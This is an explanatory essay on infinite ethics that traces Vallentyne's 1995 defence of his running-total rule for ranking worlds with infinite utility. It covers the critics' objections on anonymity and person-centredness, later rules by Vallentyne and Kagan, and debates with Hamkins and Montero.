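# Vallentyne's "Infinite Utility: Anonymity and Person-Centredness" (1995): ranking worlds that contain infinite utility

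## Why does an endless future make trouble for utilitarianism?

Infinite ethics studies how to rank outcomes that contain infinitely much good or bad. The problem is hardest for total utilitarianism, the view that one outcome is better than another exactly when it contains a greater sum of utility (happiness or wellbeing, counted in units). If the future never ends, that sum may be infinite whatever anyone does. In 1993 the philosopher Peter Vallentyne proposed a rule that lets utilitarians still compare outcomes in such cases. Luc Van Liedekerke soon objected that the rule is not fully impartial, and James Cain objected that it adds up utility by times instead of by people. Vallentyne answered both in "Infinite Utility: Anonymity and Person-Centredness" (1995).

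Physics does not rule out infinite utility. Askell (2018) points out in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics* that the measured curvature of the observable universe is about zero, which is consistent with an infinite universe, and that under the theory of eternal inflation, new regions hospitable to life never stop forming.

The philosophical debate took off with Nelson (1991), who argued against utilitarianism in *Utilitarian Eschatology*. Applying the theory requires totals that differ, so anyone who applies it seems committed to predicting that all pleasure and pain will one day stop for good or else dwindle away forever. (They would have to dwindle fast enough to have a finite sum, since 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... shrinks towards nothing and still has an infinite sum.) Nelson thinks this commitment should put off anyone who denies that value claims can entail factual ones, or at least contingent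 facts about the future, and also anyone who expects that there will always be creatures who feel pleasure or pain.

If the prediction is false and every available action yields the same infinite total, a utilitarian seems forced to judge all actions permissible, judge them all impermissible, or stay silent (Vallentyne 1994, *Infinite Utility and Temporal Neutrality*). The verdict depends on the wording of the theory. All actions are permissible if an action only needs a total that no alternative exceeds, but none are permissible if its total must be greater than that of every alternative.

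The simplest case has two actions. One produces 2 units of utility at every time, forever, and the other produces 1. The first seems obviously better, but the totals do not differ. Grouping the 1s in pairs, (1 + 1) + (1 + 1) + ..., gives 2 + 2 + ..., with nothing left over. Nelson concluded that a utilitarian has no basis for choosing between such actions, and he and others hold that more utility at every time need not make a world better. Vallentyne concluded instead that utilitarians should give up comparing grand totals, because almost anyone drawn to utilitarianism would, on reflection, want to prefer the 2s.

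### Comparing running totals

Vallentyne's replacement, which he labelled PMU*, compares the utility that two actions have produced so far:

> One action has better consequences than another if and only if there is a time after which the first action's cumulative utility is always greater than the second's.

With 2 against 1 the verdict is immediate, because the 2s lead from the start and the lead only grows. The rule also covers cases where the better action starts badly. Let a1 produce 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, ... and let a2 produce 3, 3, 3, 3, 1, 1, 1, .... The running totals go like this:

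| Up to time | 4 | 8 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 4 | 12 | 18 | 20 | 22 | 36 |
| a2 | 12 | 16 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 28 |

After the first four times, a1 is 8 units behind. It then gains one unit at each time, so it draws level at the twelfth and is ahead at every later time. So a1 has the better consequences.

In ordinary finite cases PMU* agrees with the old view. If both actions stop producing utility by some date, their running totals stay fixed from then on, so the action that remains ahead is the one with the greater sum. But PMU* and the old view can disagree when an action never stops producing utility, even if both sums are finite. For example, 1, 0, 0, 0, ... and 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... both sum to 1, but PMU* ranks the first stream as better because the second's running total is always below 1. Later versions of the rule deal with this by requiring a lead of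 at least some fixed size, as Lauwers and Vallentyne (2004) explain in *Infinite Utilitarianism*.

Other pairs get no verdict, such as 1, 0, 1, 0, ... and 0, 1, 0, 1, .... Their running totals are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, ... and 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, .... The first stream is ahead at every odd time and tied at every even time, so neither stream is ever ahead for good. *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams* (Lauwers 2014) discusses an economists' version that replaces "greater" with "at least as great". That version ranks 1, 0, 1, 0, ... higher, since it is never behind and often ahead. Lauwers sees a form of impatience in that preference. Neither version can rank 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, ... against 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, ..., because each stream is one unit ahead at every other time.

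Vallentyne originally claimed that an action that stays ahead produces more utility. In the 1993 wording, which Cain quotes in *Infinite Utility* (1995), PMU* defines what it is for one action to produce more utility than another. In *Landesman Reviews Vallentyne* (1995), Landesman liked the rule but doubted the definition. He pictured Achilles and the tortoise running laps for ever. Once Achilles has passed the tortoise for the last time, we can fairly call him the winner, even though the race never ends. But Landesman denied that always being ahead means producing more. Vallentyne had suggested that someone who reads two books a day for ever reads more books than someone who reads one a day. Landesman replied that the fast reader might read only the odd-numbered books while the slow reader reads them all. The fast reader is then ahead every evening, yet the slow reader eventually gets to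 every book the fast reader does. Landesman advised dropping the talk of "more" and telling utilitarians to prefer whatever keeps ahead. Vallentyne's 1995 phrase, "better consequences", avoids this trouble.

Choices with no best option are a further problem for PMU*. Suppose you can collect one unit of utility today, two tomorrow, three the day after, and so on, but you can collect only once. PMU* ranks collecting on any given day below collecting a day later, and waiting for ever yields nothing. Vallentyne paired PMU* with the principle that an action is permissible if and only if no alternative produces more utility, which makes every plan here wrong. This problem differs from Nelson's because no plan involves infinite utility, but Landesman thought that a good solution to one should solve both.

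### The economists got there first

Frank Ramsey met the problem when he asked, in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), how much of its income a nation that lasts for ever should save. One way to keep the sums finite is to discount later enjoyment, giving it less weight than earlier enjoyment. Ramsey called that "ethically indefensible", though he did work through some discounted cases. For his main result, he instead took the highest rate of enjoyment that the economy could reach or approach, which he named Bliss, and added up the amounts by which enjoyment falls short of it over all time. A good plan can make that sum finite, and the best plan makes it as small as possible.

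Suppose Bliss is 8 units a year. A path of 5, 7, 8, 8, 8, ... falls short of Bliss by a total of 4, and a path of 6, 6, 7, 8, 8, ... by 5, so the first path is better although both contain infinite enjoyment. PMU* gives the same answer, because the first path's running total is higher from the third year on. But the method needs at least one path that approaches Bliss. It can't rank a steady 6 against a steady 5, because both fall infinitely short of 8.

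Discounting does not have that gap, and in 1960 Tjalling Koopmans gave it an axiomatic foundation. But it has an ethical problem that grows with the time span. Lauwers reproduces a calculation in which, at a discount rate of 2.7 per cent a year, giving up a dollar today is worthwhile only if it returns about 206 dollars in 200 years. A utilitarian who thinks the date of someone's happiness is irrelevant to its value cannot accept such discounting.

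In 1965 the growth economists Atsumi and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker published rules that compare running totals without discounting, much as PMU* does. The philosopher Krister Segerberg found the problem independently in 1976. His example, as Askell retells it, is a firm that will exist forever and must choose between a policy that earns 1 a year and one that earns 1,000,000. Both policies earn an infinite sum, but Segerberg remarked that "one need not be an ideal board member" to see which is better.

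Vallentyne did not know about the economists' work when he came to the subject in 1991 as a commentator on Nelson's paper. In 1994 he thanked John Broome for telling him that it existed. Vallentyne (2007), in *Answers to Five Questions on Normative Ethics*, described the economists' solutions as similar to his own "but much more sophisticated". PMU* was therefore not a new idea in 1993, but the philosophers added an argument about whether a utilitarian is entitled to use it.

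### Pareto against anonymity

That argument needs some vocabulary. A location of value is whatever carries an amount of good that a theory adds up, such as a person or a point in time. A theory is finitely additive if it ranks worlds with finitely many locations by the sum of their values, as utilitarianism does. Two kinds of principle then look like common sense for an additive theory. The Pareto principles concern improvement:

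- Weak Pareto: if two worlds have the same locations and every location has more value in the first, the first is better.
- Strong Pareto: if two worlds have the same locations, none has less value in the first and at least one has more, the first is better.

Weak Pareto ranks a world with 2 units of utility at every time above a world with 1 at every time. It does not rank 1, 2, 2, 2, ... above 1, 1, 1, 1, ..., because the two are equal at the first time. Strong Pareto ranks the first world higher in that case too.

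The anonymity principles concern impartiality, the thought that it does not matter who has a given amount of utility, or when:

- Finite anonymity: swapping the utilities of finitely many locations leaves a world equally good.
- Infinite anonymity: any rearrangement of utilities among locations, even of infinitely many, leaves a world equally good.

A rearrangement moves amounts around without splitting or merging them. You can rearrange 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, ... into 1, 2, 2, 1, 2, 2, ..., since both contain infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 2s, but not into 0, 3, 0, 3, ..., because that would require merging 1s with 2s.

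In a finite world, adding up utility satisfies all four principles, because a sum ignores the order of its terms and rises when any term rises. In an infinite world, Strong Pareto and infinite anonymity contradict each other, and two streams of utility are enough to prove it.

| Time | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | ... |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World x | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ... |
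| World y | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ... |

The worlds differ only at the first time, where x has one more unit of utility. By Strong Pareto, x is better. PMU* gives the same result, since x's running total is always exactly one unit higher.

Rearranging the amounts in y gives x. Each 0 moves two places later, so the 0s from times 1, 3, 5, ... land on times 3, 5, 7, .... The first 1 moves from time 2 to time 1, and every other 1 moves two places earlier, so the 1s from times 4, 6, 8, ... land on times 2, 4, 6, .... Each time now holds exactly one of the old amounts, and no amount is lost. By infinite anonymity, x and y are therefore equally good. But x cannot be both better than y and equally good, so anyone who ranks infinite worlds must give up one of the two principles. Vallentyne took the incompatibility from Van Liedekerke, who used a pair of streams much like these.

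No finite rearrangement can produce such a clash. If you move the utilities of finitely many locations, the sum over those locations stays the same, and nothing changes anywhere else. So if one location gains, another must lose, and neither world is better by Strong Pareto. In the example, the first six times contain four 1s in x but only three in y, so the extra 1 has to come from time 8 of y. The 1 from time 10 must then replace it, and so on. If this chain stops at any point, one location is left worse off, so the chain must be endless.

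Finite anonymity is therefore safe, and PMU* satisfies it, because the running totals are unchanged once all the moved utilities have been counted. A complete ranking, which compares every pair of worlds, can even satisfy both Strong Pareto and finite anonymity. *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams* (2025) proves that such rankings exist for streams of utilities between 0 and 1. Unfortunately, Lauwers proved in 2010 that no complete ranking with both properties can be explicitly described.

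Weakening the Pareto requirement to Weak Pareto does not, in general, make it compatible with infinite anonymity. Imagine one person for every integer, each with a utility equal to their number, so that the utilities are ..., −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, .... Now give each person the utility of the next person up. Everyone gains one unit, so Weak Pareto ranks the new world higher, but the utilities have only been rearranged, so infinite anonymity ranks the two worlds equally. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, show that a numerical ranking can satisfy both demands exactly when the possible utility levels include no series ordered like the integers, as the one in the example is. Limiting how good or bad a life can be is not enough, because such a series fits between 0 and 2.

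The clash with Strong Pareto also doesn't depend on time. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) gives the argument for any infinite population. If everyone in an infinite group has utility 1, and the infinitely many people outside it have 0, then some rearrangement gives all the 1s to only part of the group, so that some people lose and nobody gains.

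A separate reason to doubt infinite anonymity does depend on time. Under that principle, a future in which 99 generations in every 100 have utility 1, and the rest 0, is no better than one in which only 1 generation in every 100 has utility 1, because both contain infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s. Lauwers (2011), in *Strong anonymity and infinite streams*, argues that impartiality never required this. Reshuffling a finite population leaves every group's share of the whole unchanged, but an infinite reshuffle can turn a negligible share of the generations into nearly all of them. Something that happens once a week is different from something that happens once a year, even if both go on for ever. Lauwers restricts the point to locations that come in an order, as times do. People don't come in an order, so an infinite population has no first hundred or next hundred from which to calculate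 a share that reshuffling should preserve.

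## What did the critics object, and what did Vallentyne concede in 1995?

In September 1995 the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* printed Van Liedekerke's and Cain's objections to PMU*, a response to Van Liedekerke by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, and Vallentyne's reply. Vallentyne granted each critic an important point but denied that either had shown the core idea behind PMU* to be less plausible than comparing sum totals. Only Cain's objection requires a change to PMU*.

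### Impartiality between times

Van Liedekerke held that a utilitarian should not care when utility occurs. Askell reproduces his example, which compares these two streams:

- u1: 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...
- u2: 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...

From the second time on, u2's running total is one unit higher, so PMU* ranks u2 as better. But u2 contains the same amounts as u1 in a different arrangement. If impartiality requires infinite anonymity, PMU* is not impartial.

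Vallentyne accepted that infinite anonymity conflicts with Strong Pareto, and he kept Strong Pareto. According to Askell, he called it a "core commitment of utilitarianism" and thought that in infinite worlds it captures the spirit of the theory better than the sum-total rule. He also kept finite anonymity, which never conflicts with Pareto.

This is a good answer to someone who prefers sum totals. The sum-total view treats u1 and u2 as equal only because it treats all positively infinite totals as equal, including 2s forever and 1s forever. It also isn't reliably impartial. The stream 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4, ... sums to about 0.69. If each gain is followed by two losses instead of one, as in 1, −1/2, −1/4, 1/3, −1/6, −1/8, ..., the same amounts sum to about 0.35. So anyone who adds up such streams in order of time also violates infinite anonymity. The only way to avoid this is to say that these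 streams have no total, but then the theory can't rank them.

However, the appeal to Pareto does not justify every ranking PMU* gives. In Lauwers's example, one future is good in 99 of every 100 generations and the other in only 1. Suppose the second is good exactly when the first is not. PMU* ranks the first higher, but Pareto does not rank them, because each is better at some times. PMU*'s ranking depends entirely on the order of the times, and someone could reject infinite anonymity for the sake of Pareto and still not accept that ranking.

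### Is finite anonymity enough?

Ng (1995), in *Infinite utility and Van Liedekerke's impossibility*, also kept Pareto and restricted neutrality between times to finite rearrangements. He thought the puzzle posed no problem in practice, because the universe and its sentient beings will last only a finite time, which keeps expected utility finite. But that argument requires near-certainty about cosmology, because even a one-in-a-million chance of infinite utility makes the expected amount infinite.

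The restriction might look like a device for saving PMU*, because if one swap makes no difference, it is unclear why infinitely many should. Ng replied that infinity times zero need not equal zero. Askell objects that this is true when the number of terms grows while each term shrinks towards zero, as when n terms of size 1/n always add up to 1. In Van Liedekerke's example, however, each swap makes a difference of exactly zero.

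I think there is a better defence of Ng's conclusion, and it comes from doing the swaps one at a time.

 Start with u1 and keep exchanging the misplaced 0 with the next 1:

| Swaps made | Resulting stream |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ... |
| 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ... |
| 2 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, ... |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, ... |

After any finite number of swaps there is still an extra 0, and from that time on the running total is the same as u1's. So each of these streams is exactly as good as u1. But in u2 the extra 0 has disappeared, because the swaps have pushed it back forever. To conclude that u2 is no better than u1, you have to assume that an endless process preserves value whenever each of its steps does. We have reason to distrust that kind of inference from the earlier example of a payment that grows by one unit a day, where each day's delay is an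 improvement but delaying forever yields nothing.

So there is a principled reason to stop at finite rearrangements, but finite anonymity may demand too little. Askell describes Luc Lauwers's example of a contrived rule that values a stream by the level its even-numbered entries approach. The rule ignores every odd-numbered entry, so it treats 0, 1, 0, 1, ... and 5, 1, 5, 1, ... as equally good. It still satisfies finite anonymity, because rearranging finitely many entries never changes that level.

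Lauwers proposed a stricter test called fixed-step anonymity. It requires that if a stream is divided into blocks of equal finite length, rearranging the amounts within each block leaves the stream exactly as good as before, even if infinitely many blocks change. His contrived rule fails this test because swapping the entries within each pair turns 5, 1, 5, 1, ... into 1, 5, 1, 5, ... and raises the stream's value from 1 to 5.

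PMU* does better. Rearranging a stream within blocks leaves the running total unchanged at the end of every block, so neither the original nor the rearranged stream can stay ahead permanently. PMU* therefore never ranks one above the other, but it fails the full test, which requires it to declare them equal. Its impartiality between times still goes well beyond finite anonymity. The test only makes sense for ordered locations, however, since there are no blocks without an order.

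Van Liedekerke instead proposed, with Lauwers in 1997, weakening Strong Pareto so that an improvement is guaranteed to make a world better only if it reaches a suitably large infinite group. They thought it excessive to demand that someone looking at an infinite crowd should still "see the face of every single person". Askell replies that the weaker principle allows indifference to enormous gains for any finite number of people. That seems hard for a utilitarian to accept, especially when finite anonymity has an independent rationale.

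### Adding up lives instead of dates

Cain's objection concerns whether the running totals add up utility date by date or life by life. In a finite world, both methods give the same total. Askell gives the example of five people born on the same day who each enjoy 10 units of utility a year for 50 years. Adding by date gives 50 units a year for 50 years, or 2,500, and adding by life gives 500 units for each of five people, which is also 2,500. In an infinite world, the two methods can give different answers even about whether the world is good or bad.

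Cain imagines infinitely many immortal people spread through space, with only finitely many in any finite volume. They never move, and nobody else ever exists. A sphere appears with a diameter of one foot, which grows by a foot a year. One action makes everyone inside the sphere suffer and everyone outside it happy, and the other does the reverse.

After 1,999 years, the sphere is 2,000 feet across and reaches someone who lives 1,000 feet from its centre. Under the first action, she has 1,999 good years and then suffers forever. The same eventually happens to everyone else, except those who suffer from the start. Under the second action, everyone suffers for at most a finite time and is then happy forever. The second action is clearly better. But on any date the sphere contains only finitely many people, and infinitely many are outside it. Total utility up to any date is therefore infinitely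 positive under the first action and infinitely negative under the second, so PMU* ranks the first higher.

A defender might say that PMU* was never meant for such a world, because when Vallentyne set out the problem in 1994, he assumed that each action produces a finite amount of utility at each time. But Cain's second example meets that condition, and everyone in it is mortal.

One person exists at the start, and the population triples at the end of every month. Each person lives for 80 years and one month. Under action a3, people feel fine for their first month and have a headache for the remaining 80 years. Under a4, they have a headache for the first month and feel fine afterwards. A month with a headache is worth −1 and a month without one is worth +1. Since 80 years is 960 months, each life totals 1 − 960 = −959 under a3 and +959 under a4.

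The monthly accounts for a3 begin like this:

| Month | People in their first month | Older people | Net utility that month | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | +1 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | +3 | 5 |
| 4 | 18 | 9 | +9 | 14 |
| 5 | 54 | 27 | +27 | 41 |

Newcomers always outnumber older people by at least two to one, so the running total keeps growing. Under a4, every figure in the last two columns changes sign. PMU* therefore ranks a3 above a4, even though everyone has a miserable life under a3 and a good one under a4.

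Jonsson (2021), in *Infinite utility: counterparts and ultimate locations*, gives a variant that replaces the absurd population growth with growing amounts of utility. One person is born per period, and everyone lives for two periods. The first person gets −2 and then 4, the second −8 and then 16, the third −32 and then 64, and so on. Every life is worth living, but the totals for successive periods are all negative: −2, −4, −16, −64, and so on.

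In cases of this kind, the number of people alive at once, the length of their lives or their utility at a time must grow without limit. Suppose instead that all three have fixed limits, and that the same people live at the same dates whichever action we choose. If one action is better for every person by at least some fixed amount, PMU* will also rank it as better. At any time, that action can be behind by only a limited amount among people who are still alive, while its lead among completed lives keeps growing.

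But the assumption about dates matters. Askell imagines that the same infinitely many people will be born from frozen fertilised eggs whatever we do. Under one plan, three people live in each generation with utility 1 each, and under the other, one person lives in each generation with utility 2. The first plan produces 3 units per generation and the second produces 2, so PMU* ranks the first higher. Yet every person is worse off under the first plan, and neither the population nor the stakes grow.

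Cain also raised a difficulty from relativity theory, according to which whether two distant events happen at the same time depends on the reference frame, roughly the observer's state of motion. Suppose one action brings about both a sequence of good events and a sequence of bad events, and another action prevents them all. Each good event is worth +1. The first bad event is worth −1/2, and each later one is worth −1. In one frame, the first good event coincides with the first bad event, the second with the second, and so on. The running total starts at +1/2 and stays there, so bringing about the events is better. In another frame, the first bad event comes before all the others, and each good event coincides with the next bad one. The running total is then −1/2 forever, so preventing the events is better.

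Cain wondered whether PMU* should apply only when all frames give the same result. That would remove the contradiction but leave more pairs of actions unranked. Lifetime totals don't have this problem, because observers in every frame agree about which experiences belong to which life.

### What the concession costs

Vallentyne conceded the main point to Cain. Jonsson reports that Vallentyne took the person-centred approach to be truer to the spirit of traditional utilitarianism than the time-centred one. Cain had made a similar historical point, noting that Jeremy Bentham's method was to work out each individual's net utility and then add up the results.

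Some utilitarians may disagree because, as Jonsson notes, they regard people as mere containers for wellbeing and care only about the intensity and duration of experiences. But this view offers little support for PMU*. Both actions in the sphere example produce infinitely many happy experiences and infinitely many unhappy ones, so someone who cares only about experiences would still need a reason to count them in order of date.

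The concession also affects Vallentyne's comparison with sum totals. In the headache example, adding up lives gives a total of minus infinity for a3 and plus infinity for a4, which correctly ranks a4 higher. Comparing sum totals therefore works better here than PMU* as Vallentyne wrote it. To defend the core idea, he has to apply it to people.

Some of the verdicts carry over easily, as we can see by listing people in any order and keeping a running total of their lifetime utilities. If everyone has 2 in one world and 1 in another, the first world has the higher total throughout every list. If four people each lose 2 units and infinitely many others each gain 1, the resulting world also eventually has the higher total in every list, because the gains come to exceed the combined loss of 8 however late the four appear.

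Other verdicts depend on the order in which people are listed. Suppose that infinitely many people have 2 in world w and 1 in world v, while infinitely many others have 1 in w and 2 in v. If you list two people from the first group for every one from the second, the running totals are 2, 4, 5, 7, 9, 10, ... for w and 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8, ... for v, so w stays ahead. If you list two from the second group for every one from the first, v stays ahead. People have no natural order, as times do, that would determine which list to use. Birth order is the obvious candidate, but Askell finds it quite implausible that birth order has moral significance, and using it would make the ranking depend on dates again. Later rules for unordered people had to work without such a list.

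Cain suggested a way to keep some role for PMU*. If one action is better for each individual, we should choose it. If neither action is better on a person-by-person comparison, PMU* might apply in some cases. He returned to the growing sphere, but now with infinitely many mortals alive at every instant, each living exactly 80 years. Over all of history, infinitely many people have good lives and infinitely many have bad ones, whether the suffering is inside the sphere or outside it. Cain thought that here, at least at first glance, it does seem better to confine the suffering to the sphere.

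Using PMU* in all the remaining cases can produce a circular ranking. Suppose world c contains just two people, neither of whom exists under a3 or a4. One has a life worth +2 and the other a life worth −1, and both die within the first month. Compared person by person, c is neither better nor worse than a3 or a4, because one of its two people gains from existing and the other loses, so PMU* applies. The running total for c stays at 1, which makes a3 better than c and c better than a4. But a4 is better than a3, because it is better for everyone.

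Cain said only that PMU* belongs "somewhere within" this range of cases, so he can exclude this one. But he gave no rule for which cases to exclude. Askell argues more generally against using a principle that sometimes conflicts with Pareto to rank worlds that Pareto leaves unranked.

### Different people in different worlds

So far the worlds have mostly contained the same people, which is what Pareto requires. Vallentyne saw that a person-centred view gives much less basis for ranking worlds when the people differ. Suppose that everyone in one infinite world has utility 2 and everyone in another has utility 1. As Jonsson reports, Vallentyne pointed out that the second world might contain everyone from the first, plus a hundred clones of each. For every person with 2 units in the first world, there would be 101 people in the second with 101 units between them. In a finite case, a total utilitarian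 would choose the second world. Vallentyne concluded that traditional utilitarianism should not, in general, rank a world higher because the people in it have a higher level of utility.

Jonsson adds an example without clones. In one future, every generation consists of a billion people with utility 2 each, and in another, of ten people with utility 2.1 each. Individuals are better off in the second future, but each generation has only 21 units of utility, compared with 2 billion in the first.

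PMU* gives the expected answer in Jonsson's example because it compares the totals for each generation. In the clone example, its answer depends on when people live. If each generation contains one person in the first world and 101 in the second, PMU* ranks the second higher, by 101 units per generation to 2. If the people in the second world live one per generation instead, it ranks the first higher, by 2 units to 1. The second world contains the same people with the same lifetime utilities in both cases, so a person-centred utilitarian has no reason to change the ranking just because those people live at different dates.

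Real choices often change who will exist. Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber (2020), in *Treating future people impartially implies avoiding future lives with low well-being*, point out that climate policies affect both the identities and the number of future people. Even if the number is infinite under every policy, there is no natural way to pair the people who would live under one policy with those who would live under another. They regard this as an argument for infinite anonymity, the principle that Van Liedekerke accused PMU* of violating. Vallentyne's reply to him relied on Pareto, but Pareto over people cannot compare two worlds that have nobody in common.

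## How can people be ranked when they come in no natural order?

Pareto can fail to rank two worlds even when they contain exactly the same people, because it ranks one world above another only if nobody is worse off in it. Suppose everyone has 2 units of utility in one world, while in the other one person has 3 and everyone else has 1. The first world seems clearly better, but one person is worse off in it. PMU* handles such cases by letting later gains make up for an early loss, but people don't come earlier or later in any way that matters to a person-centred view. Vallentyne and the philosopher Shelly Kagan removed the reference to time in *Infinite Value and Finitely Additive Value Theory* (1997). In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinity in ethics* (2001), Vallentyne calls that paper an "abstract generalization of the core idea" of 1993.

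They began with what they called the Basic Idea: if two worlds have the same locations, and the first is better on every finite set of them, then the first is better. A single location counts as a finite set, so for an additive theory this is just Weak Pareto. Their first strengthening of the Basic Idea, SBI1, allows some locations to lose:

> If two worlds have the same locations, the first is better if, for some fixed positive amount k, every finite set of locations can be enlarged to a finite set where the first world has at least k more total utility than the second, and this remains true however the set is finitely enlarged further.

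Bostrom (2011), in *Infinite Ethics*, illustrates the rule by comparing a world with utilities 2, 2, 2, 2, ... to one with utilities 1, 3, 1, 1, .... At the second location alone, the first world is one unit behind. Adding any two other locations puts it one unit ahead, and each further location increases its lead by one. The lead never drops below 1 after that, so the first world is better.

PMU* uses only one series of growing sets: the first time, the first two times, the first three, and so on. SBI1 covers every way of growing a set, so it requires no order. The fixed amount k rules out leads that shrink toward zero, such as the lead in running total that 1, 0, 0, 0, ... has over 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ....

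Wilkinson (2020) points out in *Infinite aggregation* that Vallentyne and Kagan did not say what the locations are. If the locations are people, SBI1 gets Cain's headache example right, since every person is better off by the same amount under a4.

### What an order adds

SBI1 does not rank two worlds when the total gains and the total losses between them are both infinite. Bostrom imagines an immortal whose days contain either 3, 2, 3, 2, ... or 4, 0, 4, 0, ... units of utility. The second life is one unit ahead on odd days and two units behind on even days. You can start with any finite set of days and put the second life ahead by adding enough odd days, or the first ahead by adding enough even days.

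For such cases Vallentyne and Kagan proposed a second rule, SBI2, which applies only if the locations have an "essential natural order". They thought that regions of space and time arguably have one and that people do not. When the locations are days, SBI2 compares unbroken stretches instead of arbitrary sets. Any stretch of four days or more contains more wellbeing in the first life, so the first life is better. SBI2 works even for an immortal who has always existed, to whom PMU* can't be applied because on any day he has already enjoyed an infinite amount.

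Since every person lives at some place and time, people could be ordered by their places or times. Bostrom uses an example to show the problem this creates for utilitarians. In a hotel with infinitely many numbered rooms, each guest has utility 1 or 0. Going by room number, one world is 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, ... and the other is 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, .... With rooms as the locations, SBI2 ranks the first higher. But the guests could turn the second world into the first by swapping rooms, so the world would improve without anyone becoming happier. Bostrom finds this directly contrary to classical utilitarianism, though he allows that some other aggregative theories might be compatible with it.

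Nor can we list people in an order of our own choosing. The catching-up criterion, which comes from Atsumi and von Weizsäcker, subtracts one world from the other location by location and keeps a running total of the differences. The first world is at least as good if and only if the lower limit of that total, the level that its lows approach in the long run, is at least zero. Lauwers and Vallentyne apply it to a world in which infinitely many people have 1 and infinitely many have −1, and compare this with a world where everyone has 0:

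| Order of listing | Running total |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, −1, 1, 1, −1, 1, 1, −1, ... | 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, 3, ... |
| −1, −1, 1, −1, −1, 1, −1, −1, 1, ... | −1, −2, −1, −2, −3, −2, −3, −4, −3, ... |

Both rows can list the same people, so a rule that accepted a ranking whenever it held for one list would contradict itself. Lauwers and Vallentyne therefore accept a ranking only if it holds for every possible list.

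Another approach is to look for a better test of impartiality. Lauwers (1997) thought finite anonymity unsuited to infinite streams, so he proposed fixed-step anonymity and built a ranking that combines it with Strong Pareto. Economists have since combined it with overtaking and catching-up rules, as in *Fixed-step anonymous overtaking and catching-up*. But fixed-step anonymity relies on dividing a stream into blocks, so it doesn't help with people, who have no natural division into blocks.

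*Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* adopts a test that does suit people. Permutation Invariance requires the ranking of two worlds to stay the same when you reshuffle both in the same way. Infinite anonymity is more demanding because it requires the ranking to stay the same even when you reshuffle only one of them. The catching-up criterion fails Permutation Invariance because reshuffling both worlds changes the order in which it adds the differences between them. SBI1 passes because it ignores which location is which.

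### The infinite soccer team

In 2000 Joel David Hamkins and Barbara Montero criticized Vallentyne and Kagan's approach in two papers. In *Utilitarianism in Infinite Worlds*, they argued that one of the approach's most inclusive principles conflicts with the idea that adding utility makes a world better. Vallentyne and Kagan had offered that principle only as a sufficient condition for one world to be better than another, and they expected someone to improve on it. The other paper, *With infinite utility, more needn't be better*, was more threatening because it rejected the Basic Idea itself.

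Hamkins and Montero's main example adapts the earlier case of one person for every integer. A soccer team has players with talent levels ..., −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, ..., and a trainer raises each player's talent by one unit. This is an improvement under Weak Pareto, but the pattern of talent stays the same. They concluded that the team is no better than before, relying on Isomorphism, the principle that two worlds are equally good if they have the same pattern of value. Because people have no natural order, Isomorphism implies infinite anonymity when applied to them.

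Isomorphism is weaker for ordered locations, because the matching between the two worlds must preserve order and distances. The same objection still arises for a series of days with no beginning and no end, since moving every talent level along by one place preserves both.

Isomorphism has appeal for a utilitarian. In the same Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, Vallentyne wrote that neutrality about rearrangements "seems also to be central" to additive theories, alongside the Pareto-like condition that conflicts with it.

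Lauwers and Vallentyne first ask what the locations of value are in a soccer team. They take them to be positions, though they add that in ethics the most natural locations are people. Suppose each player gains a unit of talent and then takes over the position of the player who used to be one unit better. Every position now has as much talent as before, so Weak Pareto does not apply, and they agree that the team has not improved. The disagreement is about the version in which talent rises at every position.

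### From four premises to Strong Pareto

For that version they argue from four premises, the first three of which Hamkins and Montero accept:

- Transitivity: the relation "at least as good as" carries over from one pair of worlds to the next, so if it holds between U and V and between V and W, it also holds between U and W.
- Sum: if the values in each of two worlds have a finite sum, the first world is at least as good if and only if its sum is at least as great. (Without a natural order, a sum exists only if every order of adding gives the same result.)
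- Loose Pareto: if two worlds have the same locations and each has at least as much value in U as in V, then U is at least as good as V.
- Zero Independence: adding the same amounts to both worlds, location by location, does not change their ranking. In symbols, U is at least as good as V if and only if U + W is at least as good as V + W.

Consider a team of beginners before and after two rounds of training:

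| | Talent at position 0 | Talent at every other position |
|---|---|---|
| Before training (B) | 0 | 0 |
| After the first round (B′) | 1 | 0 |
| After the second round (B″) | 1 | 1 |

B′ has a sum of 1 and B has a sum of 0, so B′ is better than B by Sum. B″ is at least as good as B′ by Loose Pareto. By Transitivity, B″ is better than B. So even Hamkins and Montero have to accept that adding one unit at every position can make a team better.

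For the team with talents ..., −1, 0, 1, ..., we can add the original talent levels to both B and B″. B then becomes the team before training, and B″ becomes the team after training. Zero Independence implies that the training improved the team.

The same steps prove Strong Pareto in general. Suppose U is nowhere worse than V and is better by some amount d at one location. A world with d at that location and 0 everywhere else is better than a world of 0s, by Sum. A world made up of the differences between U and V has at least as much utility at every location as that first world, so it is also better than a world of 0s, by Loose Pareto and Transitivity. Adding V to the world of differences gives U, and adding V to the world of 0s gives V, so U is better than V.

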